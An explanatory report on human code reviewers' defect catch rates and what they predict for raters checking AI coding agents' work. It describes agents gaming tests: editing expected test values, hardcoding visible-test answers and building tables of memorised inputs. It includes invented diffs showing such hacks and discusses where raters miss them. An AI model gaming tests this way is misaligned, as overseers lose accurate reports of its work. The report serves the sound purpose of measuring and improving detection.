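# How Often Human Code Reviewers Catch Defects, and What That Predicts for Rating AI Agents' Code

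## What raters look for in agent code and how their catch rate is measured

Code review is the reading of source code by someone other than its author to find faults before the code is used. Software engineers have measured for decades how well it works, often by giving reviewers a program with faults the experimenter knows and counting how many they report. AI systems now write a great deal of code, and their developers employ raters to judge it, either to compare systems or to provide a signal for training them. Among other things, raters should notice reward hacks, in which a system earns a passing score without doing the task as intended. The measurements of ordinary reviewers offer a starting estimate of how often raters will notice these problems.

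### Agents, tests and diffs

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a programming task. Earlier tools suggested code for the programmer to accept or reject. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as taking a goal, planning the changes, modifying files, running the code and its tests, and trying again based on the results. The tests form a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one.

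*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to make cheating easy. The agent works in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a list of test cases, and the script that runs them. It can edit all four, including the test cases and script used to judge its work. The test cases in the folder are called visible tests. The researchers set aside another group, called held-out tests, which the agent never sees. These make up 30% of all the cases, up to ten per problem.

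A rater usually sees a diff, which lists the lines added, removed or changed, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. Raters seldom read the whole program.

The existing measurements come from two forms of review, inspections and modern code review. Inspections, which date back to IBM in the 1970s, are formal. Participants have assigned roles, prepare alone, and then usually meet to go through the code. Modern code review is informal. A colleague reads the diff in an online tool and comments on it before anyone merges it into the main program. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a study of the practice at Microsoft, found that developers and managers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but that the reviews dealt with defects less than they expected and also served other purposes, such as passing on knowledge. Rating an agent's work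 looks like modern code review, with one reader, one diff and no meeting, but its purpose is closer to that of an inspection.

### What the hacks look like

Suppose the instruction reads: members get 10% off orders of 100 or more, and nobody else gets a discount. The existing code gives everyone the discount and leaves out orders of exactly 100. An agent returns this (invented) diff:

```diff
--- shop/discount.py
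+++ shop/discount.py
 def discount(total, is_member):
-    if total > 100:
+    if total > 100 and is_member:
         return total * 0.10
     return 0

--- tests/test_discount.py
+++ tests/test_discount.py
 def test_member_discount():
-    assert discount(100, True) == 10
+    assert discount(100, True) == 0
     assert discount(250, True) == 25
```

Lines with a minus sign were removed and lines with a plus sign were added. The change to `discount.py` correctly fixes one fault. The other remains, since an order of exactly 100 still gets no discount, and the suite passes only because the agent made a test edit, changing the expected discount on such an order from 10 to 0. To catch this, a rater has to keep reading after the plausible fix, notice that a test file changed, and check the instruction to see which number was right. A changed test doesn't by itself prove that the agent did something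 wrong, because honest work often updates tests too.

Another task asks for a function that counts the working days from one date to another, both included:

```diff
--- office/workdays.py
+++ office/workdays.py
 from datetime import date

 def working_days(start, end):
-    raise NotImplementedError
+    cache = {("2026-03-02", "2026-03-13"): 10,
+             ("2026-03-06", "2026-03-09"): 2}
+    if (start, end) in cache:
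+        return cache[(start, end)]
+    return (date.fromisoformat(end) - date.fromisoformat(start)).days + 1
```

A cache normally stores results so that a program need not compute them twice, but no computation ever fills this one. Its entries are the inputs of the two visible tests with the answers written in, which makes this a hardcoded output. The last line handles every other pair of dates, and it counts Saturdays and Sundays as working days. The diff doesn't show that the entries match the tests, because the agent didn't change the test file and a diff omits unchanged files. To find the problem, the rater has to open that file or work through a date range by hand.

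Real hacks vary in size and in how visible they are in the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a "compiler" that was actually a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists cases from real software projects, including an agent that wrote a new file into the project's test directory while acknowledging a constraint against modifying tests, and another whose logic followed what the visible tests expected. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one task, two AI judges agreed on 41 hacks, and the evidence for every one was in the record of the agent's steps, not directly in the code. A careful rater who sees only the diff could miss all 41.

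### Labelling by the act or by the outcome

Scoring raters requires first deciding which changes count as hacks. An act-based label counts a change as a hack if the agent edited the tests or hard-coded the answers. An outcome-based label counts it as a hack if the code is wrong despite its passing score. The two labels agree on most hacks but differ when an agent edits a test and also submits a correct solution, or when it tries to cheat and fails.

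Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counted a run as a hack if the agent edited a test file, whether or not its solution was correct. She chose this rule before the analysis because it is unambiguous, whereas verdicts on correctness depend on who writes the correctness check. The rule also matched the policy in her experiment, which forbade changing test assertions regardless of the result, and Gabor and colleagues had settled a similar case the same way. She then audited all 95 runs in which an agent had edited a test file. The submitted solution was correct in 70 of them. In 10, the solution was wrong and passed the altered test. The other 15 were either wrong without passing or impossible to decide. Her rule therefore gives 95 hacks, while counting only wrong solutions that passed gives 10. One should expect a smaller gap elsewhere,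 because Gomez picked nine problems with faulty tests, which gave agents with correct solutions an obvious reason to edit them.

A larger comparison comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, who labelled every run both ways. Write A for the event that the final files show test tampering, hardcoded outputs or a similar shortcut, and G for the event that the code passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Then

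- act label = 1 if A occurs, otherwise 0
- outcome label = 1 if both A and G occur, otherwise 0

When the agent could edit the tests, the test set contained 2,478 hacks labeled by the act and 333 labeled by the outcome. When the tests were read-only, the counts were 5,466 and 4,304. The choice of label therefore matters most for test edits. These counts don't indicate how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because most of the prompts told a small model to make the tests pass by any means necessary.

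Zhao and colleagues identify reward hacking from test results alone, without examining whether the agent cheated. They subtract the pass rate on held-out tests from the pass rate on visible tests and count any positive difference as reward hacking. This works for comparing agents but poorly for scoring raters, because an honest programmer who overlooks how two features interact also produces a positive difference. A rater who correctly found no cheating in that code would be marked wrong.

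When a programme asks raters to notice test edits and hardcoded outputs, it is better to label whether the agent did these things and record whether the code is correct in a separate column. The programme still needs written rules for borderline cases. Gomez does not count reading the test file as a hack. Gabor and colleagues classified an agent's deletion of the test files after a successful run as other misbehaviour, because it seemed to be a habit of tidying up.

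Here, a rater catches a hack by flagging the change and naming the hack as the reason. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish surface-level checking, evaluation that bears on the task, detection of the defect, and its successful resolution, and a person can stop at any of these points. Rerunning the tests on the discount code, for example, is checking that detects nothing.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and precision

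Let H be the number of changes in a sample that contain a hack and C the number of those that the rater catches. Let S be the number of sound changes, meaning changes without a hack, and F the number of those that the rater wrongly flags. Then

- catch rate (also called recall) = C / H
- false alarm rate = F / S
- precision = C / (C + F)
- prevalence = H / (H + S)

Take ten changes:

| Change | What the agent did | Is the code correct? | Rater's verdict |
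|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edited a test | no | flagged |
| 2 | hardcoded outputs | no | flagged |
| 3 | edited a test | yes | flagged |
| 4 | hardcoded outputs | no | passed |
| 5, 6 | honest work | yes | flagged |
| 7 to 10 | honest work | yes | passed |

When changes are labeled by the act, four contain a hack and the rater caught three of them, a catch rate of 75%. The rater also flagged two of the six sound changes, a false alarm rate of 33%. Three of the five flags were right, so precision is 60%. When changes are labeled by the outcome, change 3 counts as sound and the flag on it becomes a false alarm. The catch rate falls to 2 of 3, or 67%, the false alarm rate rises to 3 of 7, or 43%, and precision drops to 40%, although the rater flagged the same changes.

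A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a rater who flags every change catches every defect. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), an AI reviewer of scientific code rejected 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached it, a catch rate of 98%. It also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes, a false alarm rate of 58%, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. In two of the 46 rejections, the reviewer objected to something other than the planted defect, so the catch rate falls to 44 of 47, or 94%, if only objections to the planted defect count.

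*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. It tested AI models on 517 records of agents at work, 249 of them clean. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision but very poor recall, meaning that every flag was right but it missed many hacks. Precision also depends on prevalence, so a figure from a sample in which half the changes are hacks does not carry over to one in which few are. The paper's "Detection Rate" is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so it should not be used as a catch rate in calculations.

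### Figures that look like catch rates

Many industrial reports give the number of defects found per thousand lines of code. This defect density doesn't account for how many defects were present, so careful reviewers reading good code can produce the same figure as careless reviewers reading bad code. A study of code reviews by the tool maker SmartBear ran into this problem. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change before others read it, and AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found barely any defects in those. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while annotating, or their explanations had made the reviewers less critical. A commentator on mikeconley.ca leaned towards the second explanation. A catch rate would have shown which was right, but the defect density is consistent with both.

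The other figure is the share of review comments that concern bugs. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) puts it at about 15% for Microsoft, and the paper's title has helped spread the idea that reviewers miss nearly everything. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that the detection rate cannot be inferred from this share. If a change contains three bugs and a reviewer leaves twenty comments, three of which identify those bugs, the reviewer has found them all, even though only 15% of the comments concern bugs. If the reviewer stopped commenting on variable names, the share would rise but the number of bugs found would stay the same.

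### Where the true count comes from

Calculating a catch rate requires H, the number of hacks or defects present, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Researchers obtain H in three ways, each of which distorts the result.

Planting defects gives an exact count of them. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people work with an agent that returned correct code, a defect that slipped through the automated checks, or a defect that made the checks fail, so the correct answer for each task was known in advance. But the measured catch rate will be too high if the planted defects are crude and too low if they are subtle. Deshpande and colleagues told the model that wrote their hacks to avoid any that were easy to spot, which lowers the rate. They then had three engineers vet the records and dropped those the engineers rejected, which probably raises it, since a hack that experts fail to recognise may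 never enter the sample. The engineers' agreement on whether a record contained a hack was good but not complete, with a kappa of 0.776 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. People who know that defects have been planted may also read more carefully than usual, which raises the rate. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids relying on someone's choice of defects by using tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so any pass is a hack written by the agent itself.

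Another method estimates the number of defects present by adding those that reviewers caught to those that surfaced later, in use or in further testing. If reviewers caught 30 and users reported 20 more over the following year, the estimated catch rate is 60%. If another 25 defects lie in code that nobody has exercised yet, the true rate is 30 of 75, or 40%. The method therefore usually overestimates the catch rate, though counting failures that no reader of the diff could have foreseen lowers the estimate. The overestimate should be large for reward hacks, because a test edit removes the check that would have exposed the problem, and a test edit that accompanies correct code never produces a failure. Held-out tests can reveal defects sooner, but they still miss some. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which code passed both the visible and the held-out tests by exploiting a pattern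 in the test cases instead of solving the general problem.

Pooling is the cheapest method. Several reviewers read the same code, and everything that any of them found counts as the total. This also inflates the catch rate, because a defect that all of them missed drops out of the sum. Imagine 100 defects, of which 40 are invisible to everyone and each of two reviewers independently finds half of the other 60. Each finds 30, they share 15, and the pool holds 45. Each reviewer then appears to catch 67%, when the truth is 30%. A standard correction, capture-recapture, estimates the total by multiplying the two finds and dividing by the overlap: 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. That recovers the visible defects that both happened to miss, but not the 40 that neither could see. (Wrong flags that slip into the pool have the reverse effect and make reviewers look worse.)

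Much of the evidence on agents' hacks has a similar weakness, because people or AI judges mainly examined runs that an automatic filter had flagged. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 problems by hand and spot-checked some of the rest, so they treat their count of hacks as a lower bound. Jiang and colleagues measured how many hacks such a filter misses. At first they judged only runs that met a minimum length and had either passed the visible tests or changed them. When they also judged runs outside this filter, the total rose from 25,860 hacks to 34,273. A rater who caught all the hacks in the filtered set and no others would have scored 100% against the first count and 75% against the second.

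## Choosing a starting catch rate from experiments with known defects

The most direct evidence on catch rates comes from experiments in which researchers knew the code's defects before anyone reviewed it. A person working alone typically found about half of them. Group averages run from about a third to 60%, and results for particular programs and kinds of defect vary much more.

### Basili and Selby's experiment

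Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran an experiment that later researchers reused and extended. The participants were 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors, who averaged ten years' experience, and 42 advanced students in two groups. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of functions for handling lists, and a database of bibliographic references. Together they contained 34 faults, some left by the original programmers and some added for the experiment. Each participant worked on three of the programs, on separate days, and used a different method each time: reading the code, testing the program against its specification, or writing tests until they had run every statement.

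In the reading method, stepwise abstraction, the reader works out what each small piece of code does, combines these descriptions into a description of the whole program, and compares the result with the specification. For example, one function in the list program should return the first element of a list, or zero if the list is empty, but the code also returns zero when the list has exactly one element. A reader who has written down "returns zero for lists of length 0 or 1" will see the fault when comparing that description with the specification. The code had no comments, which Basili and Selby describe as a worst case for readers.

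The professionals found an average of 5.09 faults per program when they read the code. Their three programs contained 9, 7 and 12 faults, an average of 9.33. The same calculation works for the students:

- professionals: 5.09 / 9.33 = 55%
- first student group: 4.10 / 7.33 = 56%
- second student group: 3.00 / 9.00 = 33%

This assumes that roughly equal numbers of people read each program, as planned. Basili and Selby instead averaged each person's percentage, which gives about 60% for the professional readers. (The mean for all three methods was 49.8%, and reading was 16 points ahead of the average of the two testing methods, so the mean for reading was 49.8 + 2/3 × 16 = 60.5%.) The 55% and 60% figures differ because averaging percentages gives the program with seven faults as much weight as the one with twelve, and people found a much larger share of the seven. For predicting how many hacks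 a rater will catch out of a given number, 55% is the better figure because it is the number of defects found divided by the number present.

After each session, the professionals also guessed what share of the faults they had found. Their average guess was 75%, but the true average across the three methods was 50%. Code readers' guesses were the most closely correlated with the share they had actually found (0.79). Even so, a rating programme should not rely on raters' confidence instead of measuring their catch rate.

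### The other experiments

Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, set this experiment beside three similar ones.

In Hetzel's 1976 experiment, participants noticed only about 50% of the failures visible in the output of their own tests. Basili and Selby's testers did better, reporting 70% of the faults that showed in the output. Hetzel's code readers were less effective than his testers. His 50% figure is therefore not an estimate of what a reader finds, but it is a reason not to expect raters to notice every problem once they run the code.

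In 1978, Myers gave 59 developers at IBM a 63-statement text formatter containing 15 faults. Some tested it alone, and others read it in teams of three. On average they found only a third of the faults, with no significant difference between the methods. There is no reason to expect a single reader to find more than a team of three did.

Kamsties and Lott repeated Basili and Selby's design with university students and new C programs. The readers had to write their own specification from the code before they received the official one. The students found about 50% of the known defects on average, and the share of failures they observed again did not differ significantly between reading and testing.

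*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading of Code* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports an experiment with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, using code from the company's own products. Someone who had written the code, or another experienced developer, added defects of the kind that testing usually finds but a compiler or similar tool would not detect. Each developer read one piece of code with a checklist of 27 questions and another from an assigned perspective. Developers assigned the tester's perspective, for example, wrote test cases and worked through the code by hand to see how it would handle them. Across the three runs of the experiment combined, teams using perspectives found more defects than teams using the checklist, by about one standard deviation.

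The Bosch results are for pairs. On average, two people who had read the code separately found between 58% and 78% of the defects between them. If each person finds a share p, and one person's finds are independent of the other's, the pair finds

1 − (1 − p)²

If two readers find defects independently, a pair that catches 58% of them implies an individual catch rate of 35%, and a pair that catches 78% implies 53%. The true individual rates could be higher, because some defects are hard for everyone. Two readers then tend to miss the same ones, and the second reader adds less than independence implies. The true rates could also be lower, because different perspectives steer two readers towards different defects. If their finds never overlapped, each person would have found only 29% to 39% on average.

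| Experiment | Participants | Length of each program | Defects in each program | Time | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel | 39 graduate students and professionals | 64 to 170 statements | 9 to 25 types of failure | limit of 3.5 or 4.5 hours | about 50% of the failures that tests had exposed |
| Myers | 59 IBM developers | 63 statements | 15 | no limit for testers, 90-minute meeting for reading teams | about 33%, across lone testers and teams of three readers |
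| Basili and Selby, professionals | 32 programmers | 147 to 365 lines | 7 to 12 | 2.75 hours on average | 55% by one reader |
| Same, first student group | 29 students | 145 to 169 lines | 6 to 9 | 3.3 hours on average | 56% by one reader |
| Same, second student group | 13 students | 145 to 365 lines | 6 to 12 | 4.7 hours on average | 33% by one reader |
| Kamsties and Lott, second run | 23 students | 260 to 282 lines | 11 to 14 | 3 to 4 hours | about 50% by one person, across reading and testing |
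| Laitenberger and colleagues | 60 Bosch developers | 375 to 915 lines | 8 to 16 | no limit | 58 to 78% by two readers, or about 35 to 53% by one if their finds are independent |

The times for Basili and Selby's groups are averages over all three methods, as the participants estimated them.

The result was similar in a larger set of 308 industrial inspections by professional engineers over three years, where individuals found about 53% of the faults on average. Some engineers found faults ten times as fast as others, so the average is a poor guide to any one engineer.

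### Why the results differ

The choice of program made more difference than the choice of method. For Basili and Selby's professionals, the share of faults found, averaged over the three methods, was:

- list functions: 5.22 of 7, or 75%
- text formatter: 4.19 of 9, or 47%
- reference database: 3.41 of 12, or 28%

By comparison, the three methods ranged from 35% to 55%. The database was also the longest of these programs, but length is probably only part of the explanation. Four of the seven faults in the list functions are versions of the same mistake, treating a list as one element shorter than it is. Someone who notices this in one function knows what to look for in the next. The faults in the database have less in common. One makes the program ignore a valid record whose key is "ZZZ", another cuts off keywords longer than twelve characters, and a third lists a word twice if it appears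 twice in a title.

This also helps explain why the second student group did so much worse than the first. The second group worked on the database, while the first worked on the list functions. Both groups worked on the plotting routine, where they found similar shares of the defects across the three methods, 55% and 58%. If a programme measures its raters on one set of planted hacks and then changes the set, their measured catch rate could drop by this much even if the raters haven't changed.

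The catch rate also depends on what researchers count as a defect. Basili and Selby took their text formatter and its faults from Myers but left out some of the more controversial faults, which cut the number from 15 to 9. Myers's participants found about five faults on average, or a third, while Basili and Selby's professionals found 4.19, or 47%. The rate rose even though the number of faults found fell slightly. The programming language and participants also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows how much a catch rate can depend on the number of defects counted. A rating programme makes the same decision when it chooses whether to include a borderline test edit in the sample.

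Readers were also much better at finding some kinds of fault than others. Across all of Basili and Selby's groups, code readers found about 71% of the faults that made a calculation wrong, 43% of those that sent the program down the wrong path, and 21% of those that used a data structure incorrectly. They found missing code about as often as incorrect code. Fewer than one in five reported a spelling mistake in an error message, although it was in plain sight and took no reasoning to recognise. They may have seen it and thought it too trivial to mention. Either way, raters may not report a changed test, even if the change is obvious to anyone who looks at the line.

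A range is a better starting point for the catch rate than an average of all these experiments. *Applying Meta Analytical Procedures to Software Engineering Experiments* describes an attempt to combine a series of experiments on which detection method is best. The results were too different to support a single reliable conclusion, because too much varied within the experiments. The paper was about ranking methods, but the same variation affects the catch rate.

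### What reviews in ordinary projects add

Reviews of real projects are closer to a rater's work than these experiments are, but nobody knows how many defects the code contained. These reviews are mainly useful for showing what reviewers pay attention to and which defects are left when they start reading.

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. They found that 75% of the defects did not affect what the software visibly does. These defects make code harder to understand or change later, and include uninformative names, missing or incorrect comments, and functions in the wrong place. Defects that could make the program fail accounted for about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students. The remaining findings were false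 positives, which turned out not to be defects.

The developers had already tested the code and removed many of the functional defects before review, so these percentages don't show that reviewers are bad at finding such defects. An agent's code reaches the rater in a similar state, because the agent has usually run the visible tests and fixed whatever they exposed. Some of the faults in the experiments would not have survived that testing. For instance, a single test with a one-element list would expose four of the seven faults in Basili and Selby's list functions. The rater is left with defects that the tests miss, including reward hacks, which are there because they make the tests pass. These defects may well be harder to find than the average planted fault.

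The findings also show what reviewers focus on without specific instructions. A rater who remarks on names, code comments and structure may be reviewing as a good colleague ordinarily would, yet never check whether the expected value in a test is right.

Mäntylä and Lassenius's shares of functional defects are close to the share of comments about defects that Czerwonka and colleagues reported at Microsoft, 15%, and none of these figures is a catch rate. In disputing the Microsoft paper, Entropic Thoughts slightly overstates its case by arguing that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half would contain a comment about a defect. Four comments at 15% each give an average of 0.6 such comments per review, but some reviews will have two or three and others none. If every review had four comments and each had an independent 15% chance of being about a defect, the share of reviews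 with at least one would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. In practice these comments probably cluster in the worst changes, which would lower the share further. The number of reviews that mention a defect also doesn't show how many defects the reviewers missed.

The same post cites a claim that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time, and Mäntylä and Lassenius cite Boehm and Basili for a similar claim, that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. Both figures describe review as a whole, which may involve several readers and a meeting, so 60% is more suitable as an upper limit for one person than as the expected catch rate. The Cisco study claims a higher rate, 70 to 90%, but that rate depends on the size of the change and the reading speed.

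Kononenko and colleagues studied reviewed changes at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that still introduced bugs. A count of such changes is good evidence that review lets bugs through, but it can't be converted into a catch rate without knowing how many bugs the changes contained before review. Suppose every change contains one bug and reviewers catch 50% of them. Half the changes will then go into the product with a bug. If every change instead contains three bugs and reviewers catch 80%, then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of changes will still go in with at least one bug. A count of buggy changes would make the two groups of reviewers look about the same, even though the second group is far better.

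### A starting range for one reviewer

A defensible starting range for one attentive reviewer is 30 to 60%, or 50% if a calculation needs a single number. The lower end allows for the second group of students and for Myers's result. The upper end covers the professional readers, whichever way their results are averaged. "Attentive" means the reviewer reads all of the relevant code, has the specification, and compares the two. The range describes average performance over a mixture of defects, so the catch rate for one particular kind of hack could easily fall outside it.

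The starting catch rate also applies only to hacks that the rater could find in the material provided. Laitenberger and colleagues' participants could see everything they needed. Together, those who read from a particular perspective found every defect in three of the six pieces of code and all but one in the others. When the diff alone doesn't reveal a hack, a rater who sees only the diff could have a catch rate close to zero.

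There are several reasons to think that the range is too high for raters:

- The participants knew that they were taking part in an experiment on finding defects. Some had money, grades or a prize at stake.
- Every program contained several defects, so anyone who kept looking was likely to find another. A rater may go through many sound changes between one hack and the next, and has little reason to keep searching after finding a plausible solution.
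- They had far more time. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment spent nearly three hours on a program of a few hundred lines, which few rating programmes would pay for.
- The defects were in the code that participants had been told to examine. A test edit is in a file that a rater may regard as part of the checking equipment and never open.

Other differences suggest that the rate is too low. Many of the participants were students, and those in Basili and Selby's experiment were reading unfamiliar code without comments. The professionals there had mostly relied on testing in their work and had only a four-hour tutorial on the methods. Some hacks are also much easier to notice than an ordinary programming error. For example, a reviewer can see that something is wrong with a 2,900-line table of stored answers without tracing its logic.

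Raters may also have an easier task because the experiments counted individual defects, whereas a rater only has to flag a change, and one suspicious line can be enough. If an agent weakens three tests and the rater has an independent 50% chance of noticing each edit, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, since a rater who never opens the test files will miss all three.

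For test edits, the reasons to lower the estimate seem stronger than the reasons to raise it, particularly when raters have a few minutes per change and aren't told to read the tests. A programme in that position should plan around the lower half of the range until it has measured its own raters' catch rate. For blatant hardcoded outputs in code that the rater will read anyway, an estimate of 50% or somewhat more is reasonable.

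None of these experiments gives a matching false alarm rate, because every program in them contained defects and reviewers had no sound ones to flag by mistake. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a study by Siy and Votta in which 22% of the findings from 130 inspections were false positives. This shows that wrong reports are common, but the figure is a share of findings, not of sound changes, so it can't be used as a false alarm rate. A rating programme has to measure that rate separately, by including changes known to be sound.

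## Adjusting for the size of the change and the reading speed

Basili and Selby's professionals spent nearly three hours on each program, covering roughly 50 to 130 lines an hour. Few raters will read that slowly, and those with a longer change or less time should catch a smaller share of the defects. The best-known advice on how much code to read, and how fast, comes from SmartBear's study at Cisco.

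### The Cisco study

For ten months, ending in May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace teleconferencing software before adding it to the main program. They used SmartBear's own review tool, which recorded the size of each change, the time spent and the defects found. AgileConnection puts the total at 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review, and gives this advice:

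- review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time
- read no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour
- stop after 60 to 90 minutes

Above 1,000 lines an hour, it adds, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

The time limit is partly arithmetic, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. It is also based on the general observation in the article that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. That is sensible advice about fatigue, but the professionals in Basili and Selby's study worked for much longer and still found about half the faults.

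The limits on size and speed are based on defect density. According to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the researchers didn't fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so they picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. They counted any code change that would not have happened without the review, which presumably includes a good deal of tidying up. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, and 61% of the reviews found none. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour had above-average defect densities, while 87% of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour fell below the average.

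SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* goes further and claims that reading 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should uncover 70 to 90% of the defects. The Cisco study cannot have measured this rate, because nobody knew how many defects the reviewers had missed. The figure should not go into a calculation of what raters will catch.

### Why defects per line can mislead

Imagine a reviewer who logs four defects in every change, whatever its size. On a 100-line change that is 40 per thousand lines, and on an 800-line change it is 5. On a chart, this looks like a collapse in attention. Whether it is one depends on how many defects the changes contained:

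| | 100 lines | 800 lines of similar code | 800 lines, mostly routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Defects logged | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logged per thousand lines | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% | 80% |

The two large changes have the same defect density but very different catch rates. Small changes also produce extreme densities by chance. One defect in a ten-line change gives a density of 100 defects per thousand lines, and an 800-line change would need 80 defects to match it.

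The Cisco reviewers behaved somewhat like this imaginary one. According to Conley, 94% of the reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour regardless of size, and SmartBear concluded that the hourly rate was constant. The link between density and speed then follows from the definitions:

defects per thousand lines = 1,000 × defects per hour / lines per hour

At a steady 15 defects an hour, a reviewer reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, and one reading 1,000 lines an hour finds 15. The lower density at higher speed could mean that hurried reviewers miss more, or that defects slow reviewers down because they have to stop and write each one up.

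Suppose a reviewer reads ten lines a minute and spends another four minutes on each defect. A 200-line change with ten defects takes an hour, so the review goes at 200 lines an hour and finds 50 defects per thousand lines. A 200-line change with one defect takes 24 minutes, so the review goes at 500 lines an hour and finds 5 defects per thousand lines. The slower review looks ten times as effective, although the reviewer caught every defect in both.

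It is still likely that reading faster lowers the catch rate. The Cisco data just can't separate that effect from differences in the code.

### Reading speed when later testing reveals what reviewers missed

Better evidence comes from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers typically write ten programs and record their time and defects at every step. From the seventh program on, they review their own code before compiling it. Compiling and testing then expose defects that the review missed.

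Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, compared reviews that kept to the recommended maximum of 200 lines an hour with faster ones. The slower reviews caught 52 to 55% of the defects eventually known, and the faster ones caught 42 to 44%. These ranges cover two programming languages, with and without outliers. The gap of about ten points is useful, but keeping to the limit explained only 2 to 3% of the variation between reviews, many of which caught either all the defects or none. Paulk found no clear speed at which performance dropped and no detectable effect of program size, though the programs were course exercises, which are a poor guide to changes of a thousand lines.

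In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that reading speed still mattered after they allowed for each developer's ability and other features of how the person worked. This suggests that the effect isn't simply due to better programmers reading more slowly. Their data covered two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

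These programmers read their own code, so they knew what it was supposed to do. They also read it before compiling, when it still contained errors that a compiler would reject and that a rater would seldom see in an agent's code. The true catch rates were probably lower, because any defect total based on later testing leaves out the defects that testing missed.

Results from industry are less clear. Paulk also examined 162 team inspections on a project that maintained a high-reliability system. In 31 of them, the team went faster than the recommended 250 lines an hour. The faster inspections caught 72% of known defects on average and the slower ones 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a lapse in one made little difference. Teams may also have sped up when the code was easy.

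### The position of the defect in the change

A large change usually spans several files, and reviewers don't give each file the same attention. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each participant reviewed a change of five files with 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. They asked for an ordinary review and did not mention the defects.

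One defect was in a function that sets discounts. The documentation specified 10% off for customers at levels 2 to 4, but the code tested for levels above 2 and so left out level 2. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program apply a second shipping charge to UK orders.

| | File shown first | File shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
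| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the wrong discount were 64% lower when its file came last. The odds of finding the missing `break` were also lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. Overall, participants found 57% of the defects in the first file and 40% of those in the last. They had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Attention may fade over a review, or the earlier files may use up working memory. Most participants thought the file's position had made no difference to them.

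The overall catch rate was 102 of 212, or 48%, close to the starting figure of 50%. This may overstate how well ordinary reviewers do, because the researchers excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes. Among the remaining reviewers, total time spent did not predict whether they found either defect, so it is a weak sign of a good review, at least among people who have made some effort.

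Review tools generally list files alphabetically, so a file in `tests/` comes after one in `shop/` or `src/`, and raters often reach it last. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects on GitHub and found that files received fewer comments the later they appeared. Test files received fewer comments than other files even after the researchers allowed for position and the number of lines changed. Comment counts don't directly measure how many defects reviewers catch, but the pattern suggests that reviewers give tests less scrutiny. A programme can easily remove part of the problem by showing test files first.

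There is weaker evidence that splitting a large change into smaller ones helps. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers and students about 100 changed lines to review, in seven files of a computer game. The changes added a new behaviour for one enemy and reorganised the code for all enemies, and they contained three planted defects. Half of the participants received everything as one change, and the others received the two parts separately.

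Reviewers given the combined change found 20 of a possible 42 defects (48%), and those given the split change found 17 (40%). With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a real benefit from splitting. The difference in false alarms was clearer, with six from reviewers of the combined change and one from reviewers of the split change. In one false alarm, a reviewer objected that a loop never used its variable, when the variable was there to count the repetitions. Splitting may therefore improve precision without raising the catch rate. But both groups had the same total amount to read, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a rater gets less code.

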